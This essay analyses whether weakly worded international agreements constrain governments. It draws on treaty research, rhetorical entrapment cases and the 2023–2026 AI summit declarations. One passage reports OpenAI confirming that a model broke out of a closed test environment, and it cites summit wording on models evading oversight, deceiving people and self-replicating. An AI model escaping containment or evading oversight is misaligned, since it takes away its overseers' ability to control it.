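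Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may remove its restrictions early because it intends to sign and does not want to be found in violation, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty. They also found a serious fault in von Stein's model. One variable was 1 only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection and kept the rest of the model, the first-year estimate rose only from about 10 points to 14. Other choices, such as how to control for time, explained most of the gap between von Stein's and Simmons's estimates.

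For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins matched each signer with a similar non-signer. Each pair had the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar values on other measures, including signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

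The matched signers may also be unusual. In one matched sample, 66% of them still had restrictions the year before they signed, so they had much more left to change than governments that had already liberalised. The IMF generally did not let a country sign while it was restricting payments, so some of the improvement may come from this entry condition rather than the promise.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) revisited the dispute in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes weaker assumptions about how they operate. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Signing made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely among the countries that signed, and the effect lasted about a decade. It would have made them 10.5 points less likely among the countries that did not sign, which means those countries would have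 had to change more.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the number of neighbours that have accepted Article VIII affects a country's restrictions only by leading it to sign. That is doubtful, because Simmons found that governments also comply more when others in their region do. Still, 6 points, about an eighth of the raw difference between signers and non-signers, is a reasonable cautious figure.

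### What would identify a real effect

Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Doctors avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign governments to treaties. Researchers instead have to compare states or companies that signed with others that did not sign but were otherwise as similar as possible.

Matching on what researchers can measure may not be enough. Braumoeller and colleagues describe a study of whether telephone calls persuade Americans to vote. The researchers used matching to compare two groups of people, neither of which had received a call. The true effect had to be zero, but turnout in the matched groups differed by 5.6 points. Researchers can run a similar check on treaties. If signers already differed from their matches on something the treaty could not have affected, the comparison is unsound.

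Comparing states' behavior before and after an agreement can also help show its effect, provided that someone recorded what they were doing before negotiations began. A baseline from the day of signing would miss any changes that governments made to qualify. Another useful test is whether states still comply when a rule becomes harder to follow. If a currency crisis hits two similar countries and only the one that accepted Article VIII keeps payments open, its promise is a plausible reason.

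There are too few frontier AI companies for statistical methods to be of much use, so internal records would be better evidence. Suppose two companies reach the same stage with similar models. The one that signed an agreement delays its release because a required test is unfinished, and its minutes show that managers had planned to go ahead. The other releases on time. That episode would be better evidence of the agreement's effect than a year of perfect compliance reports. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power would also allow a comparison between developers just above the threshold and those just below it, unless companies shrink their models to stay under it.

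### Long lists and small clubs

Under the broad strategy, the number of signatures is poor evidence of influence. After the group dropped its clause on failed safety tests, thirty-four more governments found the text acceptable, and some may have joined because nothing left in it would affect them. Before the signing, the group could ask each government what it will do differently and by when. Governments that cannot name anything may still be useful members, but the group should not count their later compliance as an achievement. Scores that rate AI companies on their promises have the same problem, because a company can score well by promising what it already does.

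Some promises that are easy to make become hard to keep, for example when a company offers a government a large data centre in return for an exemption from testing. The broad strategy relies on old signatures to constrain governments at such moments. Article VIII suggests that signatures can have a modest effect, but under better conditions than AI declarations offer. Its duty was precise, the IMF reviewed each country regularly, and investors had money at stake. A vague declaration without a reviewer will probably have less effect. Elections can also weaken the constraint. Warren and co-authors found that governments' compliance with international commitments to open their capital markets depended partly on whether the executive had since moved left or right.

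The narrow strategy can also produce high compliance with little effect, because the six governments that accept the strict clause may be those that were going to require safety tests anyway. They could comply for years while the dangerous training went on elsewhere. Braumoeller and colleagues estimate that Article VIII would have changed more in the countries that stayed out than in those that accepted it, which fits this worry.

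An agreement with strict entry conditions can be valuable even if the governments that join are those that needed it least. The conditions show outsiders which governments are reliable, and members may then share test results they would otherwise keep secret. The conditions can also change behaviour before anyone joins, if membership is attractive enough for governments to reform to qualify. Von Stein thought the IMF had done more through its entry requirements and its encouragement of reform than through the legal promise itself.

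If the founding members do include states with frontier developers, the argument of Downs and colleagues applies fully. The penalty for cheating has to outweigh what a member could gain by it, and for a company close to a major advance, that gain could be enormous. Detention worked against tanker owners because each day in port cost them more than the usual fines. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be losing access to customers or computing power. Until a member has a model it would profit from releasing in breach of the rule, a clean record is little evidence of whether the agreement will hold.

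## How weak words can be used against those who signed them

The broad strategy relies on entrapment to give a mild text force after signing. Political scientists have studied entrapment mostly in cases where a weak party had little to use against a stronger one except that stronger party's own words.

### From a signature to a cost

Suppose a government signs a declaration that advanced AI models should pass safety tests before release, and two years later it lets a company release an untested one. Because the declaration is public, the government can't deny having accepted it, as it could deny a private assurance. But the contradiction will embarrass the government only in front of people whose opinion it values, such as its voters, its allies or the investors it is courting. Those people can't see the contradiction if nobody outside the company knows that the tests never took place. Somebody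 also has to point it out, which takes time, expertise and enough freedom to criticise without going to prison. Even then, the government will change course only if ignoring its critics would hurt it more than upsetting the company.

The process stops if any of these five conditions fails. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time.

### How the applicants shamed the European Union

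In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union opened membership talks with five formerly communist countries in March 1998, although most of its members had been reluctant. In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany among the European Community's twelve members wanted an early and firm promise of enlargement. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that influence would shift towards Germany. Economists estimated that without reform the common budget would have to grow by a fifth to two-thirds.

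The applicants could neither pay these governments nor threaten them. Most of them did 40–65% of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for about 5% of EU members' external trade. But they could cite forty years of Western speeches. The Community's founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply, and Western leaders had regularly deplored the division of the continent, which required nothing of them while the Soviet Union kept it divided. In December 1989 they declared again that they wanted to overcome that division.

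The new governments in the east treated this ceremonial language as a promise of membership, though it had never explicitly been one. They pointed out that the Community had put a clause on future membership into its agreements with Greece and Turkey in the 1960s, and that it had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, helped them by mocking politicians who made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

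The reluctant governments gave way in small steps. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of membership, but kept blocking any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced his confidence in the French president's word. The Commission exceeded its instructions by adding a sentence about membership to the draft agreements with the applicants, and no government formally objected. Each step required little of the governments at the time but made the next harder to refuse.

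Schimmelfennig calls this "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments from shared norms. The reluctant governments still saw their interests the same way, but they stopped opposing enlargement openly and fought over its terms in the talks on budgets and voting rules.

The main evidence for this account is that governments kept quiet, but they may have done so because enlargement would not affect them for years. Schimmelfennig accepts that this delay made their consent easier to get. The effects did come, when eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. Advocates of AI safety could exploit the same short-sightedness by asking governments to agree to duties that will apply only to models nobody has built yet.

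### Whether anyone has to be persuaded

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson proposed a harsher version, rhetorical coercion, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). In their model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The claimant describes the issue in certain terms and argues that a demand follows from them. The opponent can reject the terms, or accept them and deny that the demand follows. Coercion occurs when the opponent has no reply left that the public would tolerate.

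Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men have had to serve in the army since the 1950s. Israeli leaders had long linked military service to full citizenship. Druze leaders argued that their community had served and therefore deserved equal treatment, and officials found it hard to rebut this argument without going back on what they had said soldiers were owed. They accepted the principle, but equal funding came slowly.

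Neither theory requires the target to be persuaded, but they differ on how much the target must care. Schimmelfennig assumes that governments identify to some extent with the community whose norms they are breaking, and that some officials feel real shame. Krebs and Jackson leave out private beliefs because an observer can rarely tell a politician who has been convinced from one who has merely given in. In their theory, a critic needs only a public that already accepts certain ideas and can punish anyone who rejects them.

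This difference affects which governments advocates might entrap. Schimmelfennig's mechanism should work on a government that wants the respect of other signers, and fail on one that regards AI summits as a nuisance. Krebs and Jackson's mechanism could still work on the second government if its own voters care about the subject. To pressure such a government, advocates would do better to quote what its leaders have told voters than what its diplomats signed abroad.

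### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975, thirty-five governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe. The signers included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European state. The Final Act was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it.

The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, mainly to make the West accept the borders left by the Second World War. It also hoped for more trade and Western technology. It obtained pledges that Europe's frontiers were inviolable and that states would not intervene in each other's internal affairs. Western governments kept open the possibility of changing borders peacefully and by agreement, but many critics at home still thought their governments had signed Eastern Europe away.

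In return, the Soviet bloc accepted a principle on human rights. The signers promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirmed the right of individuals to know and act upon their rights. A separate chapter covered family reunification, travel and journalists' working conditions. Much of it was weakly worded, with governments promising to treat applications in a humanitarian spirit or to ease procedures gradually. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that the human rights language made some members of the Politburo uneasy. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

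Two procedural promises turned out to be important. Each government agreed to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full, so citizens could read what their leaders had signed. The governments also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review what they had done, which gave critics a date to prepare for and an audience of diplomats.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They gathered reports of specific abuses, such as the confinement of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals and the refusal of exit visas, and sent them to the governments that had signed the Final Act. Over six years they compiled nearly 200 numbered documents. Others formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, more than 240 people signed Charter 77, which cited the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants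 that Czechoslovakia had ratified. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, which gave the dissidents an official audience in Washington for their reports.

The Soviet secret police responded by arresting Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Another member, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years. In Prague the philosopher Jan Patočka, a spokesman for Charter 77, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. The Belgrade meeting's closing document did not mention human rights. By September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that they dissolved it. Anyone judging the Final Act that year would have had good reason to call it a failure.

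Historians disagree about how much the Helsinki Final Act contributed to the collapse of communist rule in 1989. Daniel Thomas gives it a large role in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, summarise the argument that such commitments by governments tend to be empty, but that activists can use them to force political change. Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), follows the network of dissidents, Western campaigners and diplomats that kept raising individual cases. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West in the later 1980s, that network had made the release of prisoners one of the things he had to offer.

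Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009) is much more sceptical about the opposition. It argues that outside Poland there was hardly any organised opposition, and that the ruling establishments brought themselves down through economic failure and debts to Western lenders. Gorbachev's unwillingness to send in troops also mattered a great deal. The same Final Act was in effect in December 1981, when Poland's government imposed martial law and interned thousands of people.

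The Final Act therefore explains who was ready to lead in 1989 better than it explains why the regimes fell. It gave opponents of those regimes a shared vocabulary, foreign contacts and some protection through publicity, and one of the original spokesmen of Charter 77, Václav Havel, became president of Czechoslovakia. But 1989 came fourteen years after the signing, and the people who used the text served long prison terms for it. Advocates who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years can't rely on a mechanism that slow.

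### Britain and cluster munitions

Entrapment worked much faster on Britain. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In February 2007 Britain and 45 other governments signed a declaration in Oslo that promised a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians.

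British officials thought they could accept that phrase. They divided their stock into "dumb" and "smart" weapons, withdrew the dumb ones in March 2007, and kept others, including an artillery shell that carried bomblets called M85s. Each M85 had a mechanism meant to destroy it if it failed to explode on impact. The officials defended the shell by arguing that very few bomblets would remain as duds.

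That claim could be checked, because Israel had fired M85s into Lebanon in 2006 and clearance teams were finding unexploded ones. In late 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, published a report that put the failure rate in combat at around 10%, far above the rate in tests. Britain's weapon was failing by the criterion Britain had chosen, reliability. The negotiators had also begun from a ban on the whole category, so governments that wanted an exception had to justify it. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. Within days more than 100 governments had adopted the treaty, which a small group of willing states had started outside the usual UN talks.

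Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) explains the reversal as the result of two kinds of pressure. Campaigners exposed the gap between Britain's humanitarian claims and the weapons it was defending. They and friendly governments also offered the prospect of praise if Britain helped lead the ban instead of obstructing it.

The phrase "unacceptable harm" trapped Britain only because the government had to defend its reading of the phrase with a more exact statement, which campaigners then tested. AI safety advocates left with a vague text could try the same thing. They could ask each signer in public what it takes "adequate testing" to mean, record the answer, and later compare it with what the signer does. A cautious ministry would refuse to answer, but a journalist can report a refusal too.

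Britain gave up relatively little, though. Its forces had other weapons, and some retired generals supported the ban. A government that asked a frontier developer to hold back its most profitable model would give up far more.

### What the ratification studies found

Successful cases are easy to pick out, so to find out how often promises on human rights change behaviour, researchers have compared governments that ratified treaties with governments that did not. Most of these treaties have committees that review states' reports but cannot punish anyone, so the treaties resemble a broad AI declaration more closely than the currency rule in Article VIII does.

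*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway controlled for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, no treaty's ratification was reliably associated with better practice, and ratification of several was associated with worse practice. For the Genocide Convention, the association with worse records appeared only when Hathaway controlled for lasting differences between countries. For the Torture Convention, it appeared only without that control. Two results for regional treaties looked favourable but did not hold when the statistical model changed.

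Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that ratified had better ratings on genocide and more women in parliament, and those that also accepted an optional procedure for individual complaints had better civil liberties. But the democracies that ratified also had more recorded torture than expected.

Hathaway did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, or monitors may learn more about the abuses of those that do. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) support the first possibility, reporting that among autocracies, past violators were more likely to sign and ratify, and that doing so had at best a small effect on their conduct. Hathaway's third explanation should worry defenders of the broad strategy. Ratifying lets a government express a commitment, and if other states reward it for that without checking its conduct, ratification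 can relieve the pressure for real change.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested both possibilities together, using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government every year from 1 (systematic terror) to 5 (rare repression), and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. Each additional treaty was associated with a slightly worse score (a coefficient of −0.069), and each additional organisation with a very slightly better one (0.0003). On these rounded figures, links to about 230 more organisations would offset one more treaty. The average country had links to about 495. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

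They called this the paradox of empty promises, in which governments ratify for show but the norms they endorse help activists press for improvement. The second half of the argument supports entrapment less than it seems to. They count organisations of all kinds, not only those that work on human rights, so the count may partly measure how open a society is. They also expect activists to influence governments whether or not those governments have ratified. If so, the help comes from a norm that most of the world accepts, and one government's signature adds little to it. Advocates would still have reason to collect signatures widely, but much less reason to weaken a text for one reluctant government.

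The finding that ratifiers behave worse may also come from changes in how monitors report abuse. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) presents evidence that the organisations whose reports supply the data have become stricter over time. Suppose a country's police beat 100 prisoners in 1980 and monitors recorded 20 cases. In 2000 the police beat 50, but monitors looked harder and recorded 40. Recorded abuse would have doubled while real abuse halved, and since countries ratified more treaties over the same years, the treaties would look harmful. When the data are corrected for the changing standard, ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights.

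Some of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results fit this explanation. In a model that allowed for changes affecting every country in a given year and left out each country's past record, the coefficient for treaties shrank to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. They had checked for reporting bias by comparing US reports on 15 countries three years before and three years after each country ratified the Torture Convention, and found no systematic increase in attention. But that comparison could easily miss a standard that tightened slowly over two decades.

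The corrected data undermine the claim that signing usually makes things worse, but they do not prove that treaties work. As The Journalist's Resource noted in summarising related research, governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify, the treaty may have some effect, or both. This is the selection problem again, and better measurement of abuse does not remove it.

### Who can use a promise at home

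Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that ratifying treaties led, on average, to better practices in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and the treatment of detainees. The improvement was greatest in the large and varied group of countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. Simmons looked for the cause among the people who stand to gain from a right, not in pressure from the UN or other states. In a stable democracy, these people often have the right already, and in a stable autocracy they can seldom organise or win in court. In the countries in between, they have a reason to use a treaty and some chance of success.

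Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, describe growing evidence that treaties are most effective in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and may make no difference among the worst abusers. They and Simmons disagree about how effective treaties are in stable democracies, but in both accounts treaties work only where people inside the country can act on a promise without being crushed for it.

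Because of the same condition, a weak AI text would put unequal pressure on the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. American critics can sue, publish leaked documents and campaign against a politician, while Chinese critics who accused their government of breaking an international promise would run serious risks. If both governments signed the same vague sentence, it would probably constrain the United States more, and American officials could cite this as a reason not to sign. Inspection or agreed reporting would reduce the imbalance, because foreign governments could then detect a breach without relying on local activists.

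### How signers get away

A government caught contradicting a text it signed can redefine the text's words. The United States ratified the Torture Convention in 1994. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that physical pain was torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. Interrogators could then use brutal methods while officials kept saying that the country did not torture. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004, after it leaked and caused an outcry.

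Governments also claim to be complying already. Soviet officials maintained that their laws protected the rights in the Final Act. The state was punishing Orlov for monitoring its promises, but prosecutors charged him with anti-Soviet agitation so that it could present him as an ordinary criminal. A signer can also appeal to another part of the same text, as Soviet diplomats did when they answered complaints about dissidents by citing the principle of non-intervention. In the dispute over EU enlargement, France and others argued that admitting new members too soon would endanger closer integration, which was also a shared goal. That defence worked badly against Germany, which had supported both enlargement and integration from the start.

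Schimmelfennig argues that such manoeuvres are harder when the standard is clear and free of internal conflict, and when the target has to stay consistent with its other statements. If an AI declaration endorses safety, innovation, national sovereignty and economic growth in the same paragraph, a signer has several respectable excuses.

A new government can abandon a country's commitment altogether. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* describes how campaigners drew successive US administrations into a long argument about the harm landmines do, which officials tried to calm with gradual concessions. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States would follow almost all of the international ban, which it had never joined. The Trump administration cancelled that policy in January 2020. A president whose supporters dislike a predecessor's promise may gain by breaking it openly.

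### Giving critics something to cite

All these escapes get easier as the wording gets vaguer, until there is nothing left to escape from. Take a clause of a familiar kind:

> Signatories affirm the importance of appropriate safety testing of advanced AI systems.

Suppose a company then releases a powerful model without outside testing. Its government can say that the company's own tests were appropriate, that the model was not advanced, or that it still considers testing important. The last answer is enough because the clause requires nothing more. Critics could accuse the government of hypocrisy, but they could not show that it broke its commitment.

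A clause that signers can breach does not have to forbid much. Advocates could propose this instead:

> By 31 January each year, each signatory will publish a list of all AI models that companies based in its territory released in the previous year and trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For each model, the signatory will name the outside organisation that tested it before release for its ability to help make biological weapons and give the dates of the test, or state that no outside organisation did this testing.

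This version doesn't ban the release of an untested model, so a government would give up far less by signing it than by signing the clause that drove away thirty-four signers. But a government would breach it by missing the date, leaving out a model or naming an organisation that never ran the test. An honest entry of "none" would comply with the clause, but critics could quote it against a minister who had praised safety testing. Companies could stay off the list by training just below the threshold or moving their headquarters. A two-day test would count the same as a two-month one, though the dates would show how long each test lasted. Because companies announce most of their major releases, a journalist could check much of the list in an afternoon.

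## How the AI summit declarations changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits and agreed on at least one joint text at each. These texts are mildly worded and have many signatures, so they are the closest thing to a test of the broad strategy in AI. If that strategy works, critics should be able to cite an early text against governments that fall short of it, and later texts should at least keep what the earlier ones contained.

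### Five texts from four summits

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was about safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration, and New Zealand joined almost a year later, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. They resolved to cooperate, build up scientific understanding and write risk-based policies, but accepted that each government's approach might differ with its national circumstances.

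At Seoul in May 2024, governments signed two texts, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. In an annex, they stated a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described the dangers in much more detail. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed the Bletchley text but not this one.

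The Paris summit statement of February 2025 has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The website Climate Action counted 61 countries. On both counts the United States and Britain are missing. The signers dealt mainly with access to AI, energy use and jobs, and the only risk they named was to "information integrity". (The Paris Call of November 2026, which also appears as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is a separate text.)

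In New Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration organised under seven "chakras", or pillars, such as science, skills and economic growth. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the endorsers as 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Under each pillar, the endorsers recognised or took note of a platform or set of guidelines, which they explicitly called voluntary. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm".

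| Text | Signatories | Notable absentees | Wording on severe harm | Duty set | Follow-up named | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | No country with a leading developer | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperate; build risk-based policies | Another meeting in 2024 | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | None; a "broad range of risks" | Support safety institutes; aim to link them in a network | Summit in France | 1 |
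| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil | "severe risks", with examples | Aim to propose risk thresholds | Proposals before the French summit; final scientific report | 2 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | None | Start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, as already agreed at the UN | Several conferences | 1 |
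| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | None | None | None with a date | 0 |

Each text gets one point for each of five features: a specific act, a responsible party, a deadline or trigger, a way to check, and a consequence for failure. A responsible party counts only if the text singles somebody out, and all five texts leave the work to the signers as a group. A more generous scorer could accept the group as a responsible party and give the Seoul ministers' text a third point. None of the five texts has a way to check or a consequence for failure.

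Since the highest score is 2, the governments had few duties to weaken, but the warnings disappeared. The word "risk" occurs about twenty times in the Bletchley declaration and about as often in the Seoul ministerial statement, but only once in the Paris summit statement and never in the New Delhi declaration.

### Loss of control

The Bletchley signers listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside deliberate misuse as a source of substantial risk, but they did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system. Six months later, the leaders in Seoul left the subject out, but the next day their ministers wrote that a model might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Scientists meeting in Beijing had proposed autonomous replication as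 a red line two months earlier. The ministers prohibited nothing, but they endorsed a description of the danger specific enough for outsiders to judge whether an event matched it.

No later summit repeated it. The signers in Paris commended the AI safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary pledges companies had made there, but did not restate any of the warnings. The endorsers in New Delhi said only that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remained important.

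People at the summit were still worried about AI risks. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that delegates had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

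Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. To cite a summit text against the American government over this, a critic would have had to go back to the Seoul ministers' statement, which mentions evading oversight. China had not signed that statement, so a critic of Beijing could have cited only the vaguer phrase from Bletchley.

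### Quoting Seoul at Paris

Critics had already tried to hold one summit to what governments had agreed at earlier ones. In the week before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement dated 30 January and compared it with those agreements. The draft contained neither the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris nor a plan to develop them later. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called it a "wasted opportunity".

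The French government did not answer Transformer's request for comment. The final statement matches the leaked draft almost word for word. The copy in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, differs from the final version mainly in one sentence, about mapping existing work on AI governance.

The critics could point to the earlier texts and a visible gap, but they could not make governments face consequences for it. They had about a week, and Anne Bouverot, the official in charge of the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The Seoul wording didn't help them either. The UK government's press release was headed *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the ministers had written of an "ambition" to develop proposals, so a government that produced nothing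 could say that it had tried.

### From 86 endorsers to 92

The published totals for New Delhi differ because governments kept joining and because some reporters left out international organisations. By Saturday 21 February, 86 countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The National (2026) also counted two international organisations, for a total of 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by the following Tuesday, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A version of the declaration in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Colombia endorsed the declaration later, bringing the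 total to 92.

India was expected to publish the declaration on the Friday, but that day its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 had signed and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government held the text back for a day and released it with 88 names.

Countries that joined in the last days before the New Delhi summit obtained no concessions on the declaration's wording, and India evidently didn't need to offer any. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, contains the draft as it stood nine days before leaders met. The final text matches that draft, except that it corrects some spelling and grammar, fills in the number of countries and lists the endorsers. A further Council note,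 of 13 February, has the same wording. But the 10 February draft was already marked "revised", so governments may have bargained over earlier versions.

### Whether breadth weakened the wording

Counting organisations, the declarations had 29 signatories at Bletchley, 28 at the Seoul ministerial meeting, 60 in Paris and 92 in New Delhi. The Paris declaration, which had more than twice as many signatories as Seoul's, dropped the warnings. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP, whose report Khaleej Times carried, that such wide endorsement of the New Delhi declaration, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", showed what kind of agenda it was.

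The New Delhi text gives this reading some support. The Paris signers had endorsed human rights, gender equality and sustainable development. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing such a draft would not be in the new American administration's interests. The New Delhi declaration contains none of those terms, and the United States signed it, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

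Paris is harder to explain this way. Its text was milder about danger than Bletchley's, yet two governments that had signed at Bletchley refused to sign it. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Britain raised national safety concerns and complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. So at least one important government stayed out partly because the statement was too thin, and removing safety wording doesn't win over a government that objects to something else.

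The French hosts also had their own reasons for leaving the warnings out. The draft of 30 January already lacked them, while the number of countries was still written as "XX". RUSI's commentators describe banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and a programme that sidelined the scientists behind an international report on AI safety. The programme also excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. France wanted to show itself as a third force in AI and to attract investment. With those aims, it would probably have written a similar statement even for only thirty countries.

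The Seoul summit produced two texts in the same week, under the same host and the same American administration. Eleven parties signed the leaders' declaration and 28 signed the ministerial statement, but the ministerial statement contained the stronger warnings. Ministers usually get more space for detail than leaders do, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still evidence against a rule that every added signature weakens a text. Bletchley is also evidence against the rule, since the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" there.

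Thirty-nine countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration without having signed in Paris, and most of their governments don't seem likely to have resisted a warning about frontier models. Bhutan, Fiji and Trinidad and Tobago, for example, have no companies that build such models, so they would have given up nothing by endorsing a warning. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that, with development so concentrated, "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in".

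If India weakened the declaration to gain signatures, it most likely did so for the American one. By 2026 the United States was the least willing to sign of the governments that mattered, and India had reasons to want its signature. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, described India as trying to lead a technological non-aligned movement while depending on large American companies for infrastructure. But India may have preferred a weaker text even without American pressure. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, presented inclusion as the summit's theme and recommended voluntary mechanisms.

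Four summits are too few to separate these causes, because the host, the theme and the American administration changed along with the number of signatories. The French hosts' aims seem enough to explain the Paris declaration. In New Delhi, the wish to bring back the United States probably helped keep the warnings out. The many smaller countries that signed probably did not contribute to that omission, and may have joined because the text required nothing of them.

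### What the American signature is worth

In a speech on the Friday of the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published the same day, said the EU endorsed the same text partly to strengthen global AI governance.

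Neither was being inconsistent. The endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty and described their joint initiatives as voluntary, so a government can oppose or favour global governance without contradicting anything it signed. Advocates can entrap a government with its own words only if it contradicts them, so they can't do that here. China was almost absent from the event, and its endorsement gave critics no contradiction to point to either.

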